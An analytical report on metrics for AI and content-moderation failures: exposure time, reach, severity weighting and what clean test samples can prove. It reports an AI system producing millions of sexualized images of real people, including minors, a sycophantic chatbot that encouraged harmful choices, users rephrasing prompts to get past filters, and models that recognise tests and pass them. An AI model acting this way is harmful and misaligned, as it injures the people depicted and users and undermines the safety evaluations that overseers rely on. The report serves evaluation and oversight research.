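The time from a failure's introduction to its verified fix best measures what users went through, because they were exposed the whole time. The time from detection to fix is a fairer test of the response staff, who can't fix a problem they don't know about. Publishing both would show how much of the delay came before detection. For GPT-4o, about three of the five days passed before OpenAI recognized the problem, so faster detection could have saved more time than a faster rollback.

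### Snap's one-minute median

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a median of about one minute for acting on users' reports in the second half of 2025. Snap's clock starts when the company detects a violation or receives a report and stops when it takes final action on the content or account. If a post had been visible for three weeks before anyone reported it, and Snap removed it a minute after the report, the recorded time would be one minute.

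In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the time from posting to removal. They used a public EU database in which platforms file a statement for each moderation decision, and kept only the 2024 cases that platforms had labeled as illegal content. The estimated mean delay was 136 days for Snapchat, 6 for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram and 286 for YouTube.

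The starting point explains only part of the gap between one minute and 136 days. The Snapchat estimate uses just 2,142 cases, whereas Snap took more than 10 million enforcement actions in the second half of 2025 alone. Platforms classify over 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own terms rather than as illegal, so the remaining cases may be unusually slow ones, such as legal complaints. YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright claims, which make up 92% of its cases, and its mean delay for hate speech was 12 days. Still, most platforms report a median of under 24 hours after being notified, and Truong and colleagues infer that a large part of the delay occurs before anyone detects or flags the content.

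A median also hides the slowest cases. Suppose a platform removes 99 posts after one minute each and one post after 30 days. The median is one minute, but the mean is about seven hours. If all the posts drew views at the same constant rate, the 30-day post would account for 99.8% of the views.

Snap acted on 20,283 terrorism and violent extremism violations that its software had found, in a median of 11 minutes, and on 1,981 that users had reported, in a median of 1 minute. For all 22,264 together, it gives a median of 1 minute. If all three medians are right, at least 11,132 cases took about a minute or less. At most 1,981 of those came from users, so at least 9,151 of the cases found by software (45%) were that quick. Half of the software's cases took about 11 minutes or longer, which leaves at most about 5% in between. The software seems to have produced one very fast group of cases and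 one much slower group, which readers could not tell from either its own median or the overall median alone.

Some cases are slow for good reasons. In a meeting reported by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed child safety program, Snap said its 48-hour limit for responding to trusted flaggers (specialist organizations that report illegal content) is for complex cases where it needs more information, and that its median response time is much lower. The median would be the same whether the hardest cases took two days or two months. Publishing the time within which Snap finishes 95% or 99% of cases would show the difference.

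Violations that Snap never acts on have no removal time, so they don't affect the median. Users sent 22.1 million reports in the half year, and Snap took 6.9 million enforcement actions in response. Many of the other reports were probably unfounded or duplicates, but the median leaves out any that Snap wrongly rejected, however long the content stayed up.

Handling reports faster may do little to reduce how much violating content users see. Snap's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 gave a median handling time of about ten minutes for reported content and a violative view rate of 0.01%. Two years later, the median had fallen by 90% and the published view rate was still 0.01%. Rounding could hide a real change, but there is reason to expect only a small one. Saving nine minutes makes little difference if a post has already been visible for days, and faster handling has no effect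 on violations that nobody reports.

The British regulator Ofcom has also had to treat speed and effectiveness separately. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the social network X's first quarterly report to Ofcom showed faster reviews of suspected hate and terror content, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content.

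### From duration to reach

The number of failed exposures depends on the failure rate and the traffic on each day that the failure lasts:

R = r₁ × T₁ + r₂ × T₂ + … + rₙ × Tₙ

Here r is the failure rate on a given day, T is the number of exposures that day, and n is the number of days until the fix. If r and T stay the same each day, R is r × T × n. R counts exposures, so it can include the same person more than once.

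Suppose a chatbot handles 500 million messages a day and has two faults. One makes it invent quotations in 20 of every 100,000 messages for 3 days, until engineers fix it. The other makes it give wrong drug doses in 2 of every 100,000 messages for 60 days.

| | Invented quotations | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Failed messages a day | 100,000 | 10,000 |
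| Days until the fix | 3 | 60 |
| Failed messages in total | 300,000 | 600,000 |

The invented quotations have ten times the failure rate of the wrong doses, but the wrong doses appear in twice as many messages overall, overtaking the quotations on day 31. A fault this rare is also harder to notice, so it is more likely to last that long. A company that investigates only its highest failure rates may therefore miss the failure that affects more messages.

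By the same formula, the total also depends on how complete a fix is. If the engineers blocked 90% of the invented quotations on day 3 and found a complete fix only on day 30, another 270,000 bad messages would get through. The total would be 570,000, although the company could report that it had mitigated the failure in three days. A gradual release can reduce reach without changing time-to-mitigation. If the faulty update had gone to only 1% of traffic for the first three days before the company withdrew it, the total would have been 3,000, a hundredth of the total for a full release withdrawn at the same time.

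The public can put only a loose upper limit on the reach of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and the update was public for five days, so it could have reached at most roughly 500 million people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of them received a harmful answer. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 500,000 people, and 1 in 100,000 would mean 5,000. OpenAI could have narrowed this range by running a grader on a sample of conversations from that period.

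### How far removed posts had already spread

Some platforms publish figures on reach before removal. When YouTube introduced its violative view rate in 2021, it also said that it removed 75% of violating content before the content had received 10 views. This figure is a share of videos, so it does not measure how many views the removed videos received in total. If 750 of 1,000 removed videos had 5 views each and the other 250 averaged 2,000, those 250 would account for more than 99% of the views.

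The percentage can also rise without any benefit to viewers. If spammers uploaded another 1,000 videos and YouTube deleted them immediately, the share removed before 10 views would go from 75% to 87.5%, but viewers would still have seen the same banned videos. It would be more informative to report the total views on removed videos and how many of those views went to the most popular ones.

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, proposed a different measure called prevented dissemination. They predicted how much engagement (likes, comments and shares) a removed post would have drawn if it had stayed up, and calculated the share that removal prevented. If a post would have drawn 1,000 engagements and Facebook removed it after 750, the prevented share is 25%.

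Removals on Facebook prevented only an estimated 24–30% of predicted engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The researchers followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. Posts typically gathered half of their engagement within three hours and 83.5% within 48 hours. The top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of all engagement in that language, so a platform that checks these few posts quickly can prevent much more exposure than one that reviews everything in order of arrival.

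The low share may partly reflect how the researchers collected their data. They checked English-language posts only every six hours, so they would have missed many that Facebook removed soon after posting, and early removals prevent the most engagement. Most of the removed posts were some form of spam, and engagement is only a rough guide to views. The estimate is good evidence that removing posts after they have been up for hours does little, but it probably understates the overall effect of Facebook's moderation.

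Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Content had usually reached most of its typical audience before Facebook removed it. During the crisis, the researchers saw a meaningful change only after six days and two announcements of stricter moderation.

### Models of removal delay

Predicting what faster removal would achieve requires a model of how posts spread. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) used a Hawkes process, in which each post prompts further posts and the effect fades with time. They fitted it to Twitter discussions under two hashtags they considered potentially harmful, #climatescam and #americafirst.

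Two quantities determine the result. The potential harm, n\*, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly causes. The half-life is the time it takes to cause half of them. If n\* is below 1, a post and all its descendants add up to 1 / (1 − n\*) posts on average. Removing each harmful post after a delay lowers n\* to a smaller value, m, so the share of harm that removal prevents is:

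1 − (1 − n\*) / (1 − m) = (n\* − m) / (1 − m)

For #climatescam, n\* was 0.75 and the half-life was about 7.5 minutes. Removal after 24 hours lowers n\* to about 0.65, which reduces the average total from 4 posts to about 2.8 and prevents 29% of the harm. For #americafirst, n\* was 0.44 and the half-life was about 14 minutes, and removal after 24 hours prevents 13% of the harm. Removal prevents a larger share of harm for the more contagious topic because each post it prevents would have led to more posts.

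Removing a post after a full day can still prevent some of its effect, even when half of that effect comes within minutes, if the post's influence has a long tail. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed such a tail, with about 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post arriving after the first day. If the effect had instead halved every 7.5 minutes, removal after 24 hours would prevent practically nothing. The Facebook data support a long tail. After 48 hours, 16.5% of engagement was still to come, whereas almost none would have been left if engagement had halved every three hours.

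Other assumptions make the results look better than they would be in practice. The model measures time from when someone posts the content, whereas legal deadlines usually run from when someone reports it. A post that nobody reports for two days would stay up for three days under a 24-hour rule. Schneider and Rizoiu also assumed that the platform removes every harmful descendant on the same schedule, but it would miss some, and those would keep spreading.

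Truong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated about 10,000 accounts on a network derived from Twitter data, with users posting and resharing what they saw in their feeds. Within a run, an illegal post had the same chance of removal at each step. They varied that chance between settings to produce average delays from 2 hours to 739 days. They ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

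When removal took under nine hours on average, it cut the number of users who saw illegal content, and the number of times they saw it, by 95% or more. When it took one day on average, the reduction was only about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, removal had a negligible effect on the share of illegal content in users' feeds. The estimated delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were all longer than that.

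With the same one-day delay, this model gives a 60% reduction, compared with 13% and 29% in Schneider and Rizoiu's. Part of the reason may be that the delay in this model is an average, which includes many quicker removals. With a fixed chance of removal, 22% of posts would be gone within six hours, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu left every post up for exactly 24 hours. Truong and colleagues are more pessimistic because the delays they measured run to weeks or months.

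Their conclusion is less convincing for YouTube than for a fast-moving network. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that a typical YouTube post takes 8.8 days to draw half its engagement, compared with 24 minutes on Twitter. If views of hateful videos declined at that rate, and YouTube removed them after 12 days on average, a simple calculation with exponential curves suggests that removal would still prevent about half the views. The simulation also leaves out recommended posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and many people find videos through such recommendations. In both models, the first hours matter most on fast networks, but neither model gives a single delay that would suit every platform.

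### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, X users used Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to generate sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. Grok's account posted the images publicly in reply to requests, so outsiders could count and sample them. They could not do this in the dispute over Claude Opus 4.6 because those conversations were private.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Just over half showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. A Google model labeled the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions.

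In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained the total number of images from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They also reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had labeled a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

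| Estimate by | Period | All images posted | What it counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | Not estimated | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31–Jan 8 | 4.4 million | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29–Jan 8 | 4.6 million | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65% | 3.0 million |

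The estimates of 1.8 and 3.0 million cover different sets of images. The Center included men and children, and counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and called their own estimate conservative. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, since with 20,000 images the margin of error on 65% is less than one percentage point. A separate count also supports the scale. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, or about 160,000 a day. The Center's total is equivalent to about 270,000 a day. The other top five websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour.

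The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size from an overlapping period. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. The two studies used different definitions and mostly different days, and age is hard to judge from a picture. By either estimate, there were thousands of these images within two weeks.

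The OECD's incident monitor covers all of this in a single entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The entry refers to about 3 million "non-consensual" images, though the Center's criteria, as Conger and colleagues describe them, concerned what an image showed, not whether the person in it had agreed. Most people probably had not, since 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok in Bouchaud's data were to somebody else's post. But those replies included requests of every kind, so the percentage does not prove that all 3 million images were non-consensual.

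The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31. That day, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days the account posted 14 times as many images. The share of sexualized images seems to have changed much less. It was already 53% in Bouchaud's sample, though that sample includes the first two days of the surge and uses a somewhat different definition. Most of the growth in harm therefore came from traffic, T in the reach formula, rather than the failure rate. Someone who monitored only the percentage of sexualized images could have missed most of that growth.

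These totals give the number of failures, counted as images, but not how many people saw the images or how many different people they depicted. An image of a celebrity might reach millions, while one of a classmate could do great harm with a few dozen viewers.

Time-to-mitigation depends on which events mark the start and end of the failure. The Independent dates Grok's photo-editing feature to December 29, its restriction to paying users to January 9, and further limits on undressing people to January 14. The failure therefore lasted 11 or 16 days, depending on which restriction counts as the fix. According to DW, X said that the January 14 measures applied to all users, including paid subscribers. But AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could still make sexualized images with Grok on January 20, so any verified fix came more than 22 days after the feature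 appeared. An earlier starting point is also defensible, because xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X grew throughout December.

X could have known about the problem well before it restricted the feature. Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two girls around the end of December, and Musk warned users on January 3 against making illegal content. X limited the feature to subscribers 6 days after that warning and announced a block for everyone 11 days after it. During the peak, each day of delay added roughly 200,000 to 320,000 sexualized images, based on the two estimates of the share of images that were sexualized.

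The restrictions did have an effect on X. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in under 10% of Grok's images by January 13–14, down from about half. Verified users had made 22% of Grok's images before X restricted the feature to subscribers. If those users had continued at the same pace and everyone else had stopped, the number of images showing people in minimal attire would have fallen by about 95%. This estimate covers only images that the Grok account posted on X. Conger and colleagues reported that the limits did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Part of the fall on X could therefore be due to users moving to places where outsiders can't count the images.

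The later evidence is mixed. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on a *WIRED* investigation in which researchers said that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. *WIRED* also found fully explicit videos of apparently synthetic women, and users who got around the filters by indirectly describing what they wanted. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points to weaknesses that preceded the surge. X's three annual risk reports to the EU had not assessed Grok, and internal documents reportedly showed that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

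### What a fix leaves behind

Fixing a model stops new failures but leaves the old outputs wherever people have saved or posted them, whereas removing a video from a platform stops further views of that copy. Bouchaud found on January 2 that most of the Grok images were still on X despite the apology. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15, and some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. A full account of such a failure should therefore include both how long it took to stop new images and how long it took to remove existing ones. Neither measure covers copies that people have downloaded and can share again years later.

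Text can have lasting effects too. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medicine because the sycophantic version encouraged it. OpenAI could have contacted users whose conversations showed signs of serious harm, but finding them would have meant searching private conversations.

A failure can also continue in older versions of a model. Developers often sell several versions at once through an API, because businesses don't want their products to change without warning. If a developer fixes only the newest version, customers on older ones still have the failure. Suppose the chatbot that invents quotations is fixed after 3 days, but 10% of its 500 million daily messages come from products that use the faulty version for another 180 days. Those products would produce 10,000 failures a day and 1.8 million in all, six times as many as before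 the fix. The developer can prevent this by repairing or withdrawing the old version, unless it is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because the developer has no control over the copies.

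## Severity weighting and rare catastrophic failures

Incident counts, failure rates and reach give every failure the same weight, regardless of severity. In the earlier example of two chatbot faults, an invented quotation that might embarrass a student and a wrong drug dose that might kill a patient each added one failed message to the total. A violation rate likewise counts a rude reply the same as one that encourages a suicide.

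Severity weights correct for this. If analysts sort failures into k levels of severity, the weighted total is:

H = w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + … + wₖ × nₖ

Here n is the number of failures at a level and w is that level's weight. An unweighted count is the same sum with every weight set to 1, so leaving out the weights means assuming all failures are equally bad.

### Ranks and weights

People can rank harms if they agree on which of any two is worse. Most would rank a death above a broken arm and a broken arm above an insult. An analyst can use a ranking to count the failures at each level or find the median level, but not to add up the harms, because a ranking doesn't show how many insults are as bad as a death.

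Ranking failures by severity is sometimes enough to compare two systems. If one system has more failures than the other at or above every severity level, it is worse under any weights that respect the ranking. But if one system has more failures overall and the other has more severe ones, which is worse depends on the weights. Suppose that, with the same amount of use, system A has 1,000 minor failures and 1 severe one, while system B has 100 minor failures and 5 severe ones. If a minor failure has a weight of 1, system B is worse only when a severe failure has a weight above 225.

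| | Minor failures | Severe failures | Total if severe = 10 | Total if severe = 225 | Total if severe = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,225 | 2,000 |
| System B | 100 | 5 | 150 | 1,225 | 5,100 |

A has 900 more minor failures and B has 4 more severe ones, so the two tie when a severe failure counts as much as 900 ÷ 4 = 225 minor ones. A looks worse below that weight, and B looks worse above it. Few people would choose a weight below 225 if "severe" means a death and "minor" means a rude reply, but many would if "severe" means an afternoon's lost work. An analyst who doesn't want to choose a weight can publish the break-even figure and let readers decide whether their own weight is higher or lower.

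Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. With a weight of 1,000, B's total is more than twice A's, but nearly all of that difference comes from B's four additional severe failures. If both systems had the same true rate of severe failures, six such failures would still split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

Health researchers have faced the same problem and have an established way of setting weights. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the toll of illnesses and injuries around the world, gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). For the 2010 edition, researchers described pairs of people with different health problems to thousands of respondents in several countries and asked which person was healthier. The size of the majorities helped researchers estimate how much worse one condition was than another, since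 a 95% majority suggests a larger gap than a 55% one. To fix the ends of the scale, researchers also asked people to compare preventing deaths with preventing illnesses.

Researchers could do the same for AI failures, with pairs such as a leaked medical record and a wrongful arrest. The weights would depend on whom they asked and how they described the harms, but anyone could check and repeat the procedure.

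### How researchers grade AI incidents

Current scales for AI incidents mostly rank harms. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT tracker's language model rates every incident from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" in each of 13 categories. Ten of these come from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The tracker's staff added the other three, which are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

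MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published detailed definitions for a ten-category version of the scale, which it gave to experts who were forecasting AI risks. Three of the categories look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
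| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

These levels suit forecasts of worldwide disasters better than comparisons of products. One death and 99 deaths share a level, so a chatbot linked to one suicide would get the same level as one linked to 50. A loss of $50 billion has no level. Anyone who used the level numbers, 1 to 5, as weights would count a $50 million loss as only 1.5 times as bad as a $500,000 loss.

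Adding up ratings from different categories is even harder to justify. Mylius (2025), who developed the tracker's classification tool, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories, so a "Substantial" privacy breach need not be as bad as a "Substantial" physical harm. Yet MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, which makes sense only if the levels are roughly comparable.

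The ratings are also rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. In the financial category, one level is a factor of about 100. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* draws a similar distinction between tangible harm, which people can observe and record fairly consistently, and intangible harm, which they can't observe directly. Any weighted total that includes humiliation or discrimination will therefore rely partly on the least consistent ratings. The tracker also rates one incident at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

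Abraham and colleagues weighted AIID's 75 self-driving incidents by severity, giving a negligible incident a weight of 1, a minor one 3, a substantial one 10 and a severe one 50. They modelled their scale on KABCO, which ranks road crashes from property damage (O) to death (K) but doesn't assign them numbers, so the researchers chose the weights themselves. The unweighted series was flat (p = 0.775), while the weighted one rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078), which they took as a hint that incidents might be becoming more serious.

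They also found a serious defect in their severity measure. No incident was rated "Severe", not even the fatal crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings came from a field in the MIT tracker that assesses an incident's implications for national security, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*. Only three of the 75 incidents were rated "Substantial", and neither crash was among them, so each death had a weight of 1 or 3. Allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software had a weight of 10.

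If each of the two crashes had been given a weight of 50, together they would have made up more than a third of the total weight of all 75 incidents. Both happened in the first half of the period, so by a rough calculation the monthly rise of 0.011 would have become a fall of about 0.006, assuming no other fatal crash needed the same correction. The weighted trend is therefore not evidence that self-driving incidents are getting worse. Using the tracker's physical-harm scale instead would have solved only part of the problem, because a single death is "Substantial" on that scale and would get the same weight as the allegations against Tesla.

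### Indexes that use only ranks

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that precise severity scores are often arbitrary and that curators of incident databases frequently rate the same incident differently. It proposes an index, AIH, that uses only the order of the severity levels. The index is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level. A higher value means that more of the incidents are near the top of the scale.

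But the area depends on how far apart the ranks are on the plot, and AIH spaces them evenly. For m levels, the geometry gives:

AIH = (average rank − ½) / m

Vei and colleagues note that AIH is a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks. Averaging ranks treats the step from "Negligible" to "Minor" as equal to the step from "Severe" to "Catastrophic". AIH therefore does use numerical weights (1, 2, 3 and so on), and these are hard to defend when the top levels include millions of deaths.

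AIH is an average, so it also describes the mix of harms rather than their total. System B above has a higher average severity than system A under any weight greater than 1, because a larger share of its failures are severe. If B had another 10,000 minor failures, its AIH would fall even though the total harm would rise.

The results also vary with the data. Vei and colleagues used AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and found the highest concentrations in political and physical harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) calculated AIH from the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct harm, malicious content ranked first, while democracy and physical harm ranked sixth and seventh out of ten. Every incident in the MIT data has a rating for every category, so a category in which few incidents do any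 harm scores low, however bad those few are.

The main purpose of the 2026 paper was to combine the tracker's separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each category, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five levels in all three sets of ratings. They measured how unevenly these counts were spread, using multidimensional versions of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. The Lorenz zonoid in the title is a shape that extends the usual inequality curve to several dimensions. The resulting ranking of categories is almost the reverse of the old one.

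| Harm category | AIH, direct harm | Rank | Distance-based Gini index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 9 | 0.459 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The reversal occurs because the Gini index is high when incidents bunch together at one level, whichever level that is. If every incident were rated "Negligible" in all three sets of ratings, the formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident with a rating above "Negligible" for direct environmental damage. Environmental harm therefore ranks first because hardly any recorded incidents caused it.

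Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when people set priorities. The data don't support that suggestion, since a category with no harm would rank first. A table of how many incidents reached each severity level would be more useful than either index and would let readers apply their own weights.

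### Snap's rate for severe harms

Snap reports something close to such a table. Besides its overall violative view rate of 0.01%, it publishes a rate for what it calls severe harms, so readers can track the worst violations without accepting anyone's severity weights. In the second half of 2025, Snap put this rate at 0.0003%, or 3 per million views.

The same report gives a rate of 0.00105% for child sexual exploitation and abuse, more than three times the severe-harm rate. This is hard to reconcile with Snap's *Community Guidelines*, which state that severe harms "include child sexual exploitation, terrorism, and violent extremism". If all views of child exploitation counted as severe, the severe-harm rate would be at least 0.00105%. Even allowing for rounding, at most a third of those views can be in the severe category, and only if no other views are. Snap's report for the first half of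 2025 has a similar gap, with 0.0003% for severe harms and 0.00096% for child sexual exploitation and abuse, so this is not a one-off error.

Snap may count only part of the exploitation category as severe. Snap's *Severe Harm* page, updated in September 2026, says that such categories "frequently" meet the threshold, which implies that some cases don't. The page's examples include sharing "third-party imagery" of child sexual exploitation, so pictures that teenagers take of themselves may fall outside it. In the first half of 2025, Snap said that growth in its exploitation category came mainly from material that broke its rules but was not illegal in the United States. Snap doesn't say whether it leaves such material out of the severe rate, and its *Transparency Report Glossary* has no entry for severe harm, so it is unclear what the 0.0003% covers.

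Without a definition, readers can't tell whether the rate changed because users saw something different or because Snap changed what it counted as severe. The glossary also indicates that Snap's view rates cover only content that somebody reported or that Snap found and acted on. Both figures omit abuse that nobody reports and no software recognizes, so the true rates are probably higher.

### What a clean record can rule out

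Weights are no help with a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. To judge such a risk, an analyst needs to know how high the failure rate could be when a sample contains no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

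Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, gives the exact numbers for small samples: 29 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials also have to be run under the conditions in which people will use the system.

At the scale of a popular chatbot, even very large clean samples leave room for many failures:

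| Random messages with no failure | Upper limit on the rate | Failures still possible per day at 1 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure failures as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would still happen 100 times a day, but a sample of a million messages would have a 90% chance of containing none.

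Severity weights greatly increase the uncertainty caused by rare failures. Suppose a company checks a million random conversations and finds 1,000 minor failures and no catastrophic ones. If a catastrophe counts as much as a million minor failures, the observed weighted total is 1,000. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is about three per million conversations, so the true total could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3 million. For failures this severe, the weighted total depends almost entirely on a rate that the sample is too small to measure.

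*R-BED* adds that a small expected harm never makes an irreversible or prohibited harm acceptable. This is a value judgment, and a company could follow it by setting a fixed limit on such failures instead of weighting them. The company would then need evidence that the system stays below the limit, which is just as hard to get from a random sample.

Once a product is in use, its maker could have a grader check every message. If the product handled a billion messages a day and 100 of them were real failures, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside those 100 failures. A large company could pay people to read that many messages. But this works only for failures the grader can recognize, and it finds them after users have received the answers.

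The public incident record has one advantage over a sample here, because it covers all use and people rarely overlook a disaster. If a year passes without an AI system causing one, we can use the rule of three to rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of more than three a year at the same level of use. If there had been ten times as many messages that year, the upper limit on the rate per message would be ten times lower, but the limit on the yearly average would still be three disasters.

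### How strong is a clean test?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no failures should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. Kaur considered a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, finding no failures multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the result is almost worthless. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds.

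Kaur uses this to answer critics who dismiss safety tests as nearly worthless. For failures that happen once in 100 prompts, a test of this size with no failures is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure would be for the higher one. The same test is weak evidence about rare failures, so a company should say in advance which failure rates its test can rule out.

### Targeted tests

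These limits apply to tests that wait for a rare failure to occur. Developers can learn more by creating the dangerous situation. As in the dispute over Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate in use is d × p, where d is the share of use that involves a banned request and p is the chance that the model complies. Suppose 1 in a million messages asks for help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses all 3,000 such requests in a test. This result puts p below 1 in 1,000, so d × p is below 1 in a billion. A random sample would need 3 billion messages without a failure to show the same.

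This is a strong reply to the claim that such low rates cannot be measured, but it assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Someone determined to build a weapon will rephrase a request until it works, so p may be far higher for the most dangerous users.

Kaur's calculations show that how informative a targeted test is depends on the testers' success rates with both high-risk and low-risk models. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful output from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of low-risk ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is high-risk fall by a factor of nine. A test with ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds with 85% of low-risk models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The percentages are invented, and estimating them for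 a real team would require models whose risk is already known.

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so it gives far too low a limit for a model that recognizes tests. Such a model may pass 10,000 times for the same reason, and the developer learns little more from those passes than from one.

### Near misses

Near misses are evidence about disasters that haven't happened. In the sepsis case from AIID, one safeguard reportedly failed but another, the clinician's check, worked. A hospital that logs such cases can estimate how often each safeguard fails, and then how often all of them would fail at once.

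The second estimate is difficult because safeguards may fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases and are independent, both fail once in a million. *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence and gives the limits that hold in every case:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b are the two failure rates. In the example, the chance that both safeguards fail could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. The upper figure is a thousand times the estimate for independent safeguards, and it is plausible if a company uses the same language model to write answers and to check them, because a request that causes an error in writing may well cause one in checking. Testers can measure the overlap by running the same dangerous cases with a safeguard switched on and then off.

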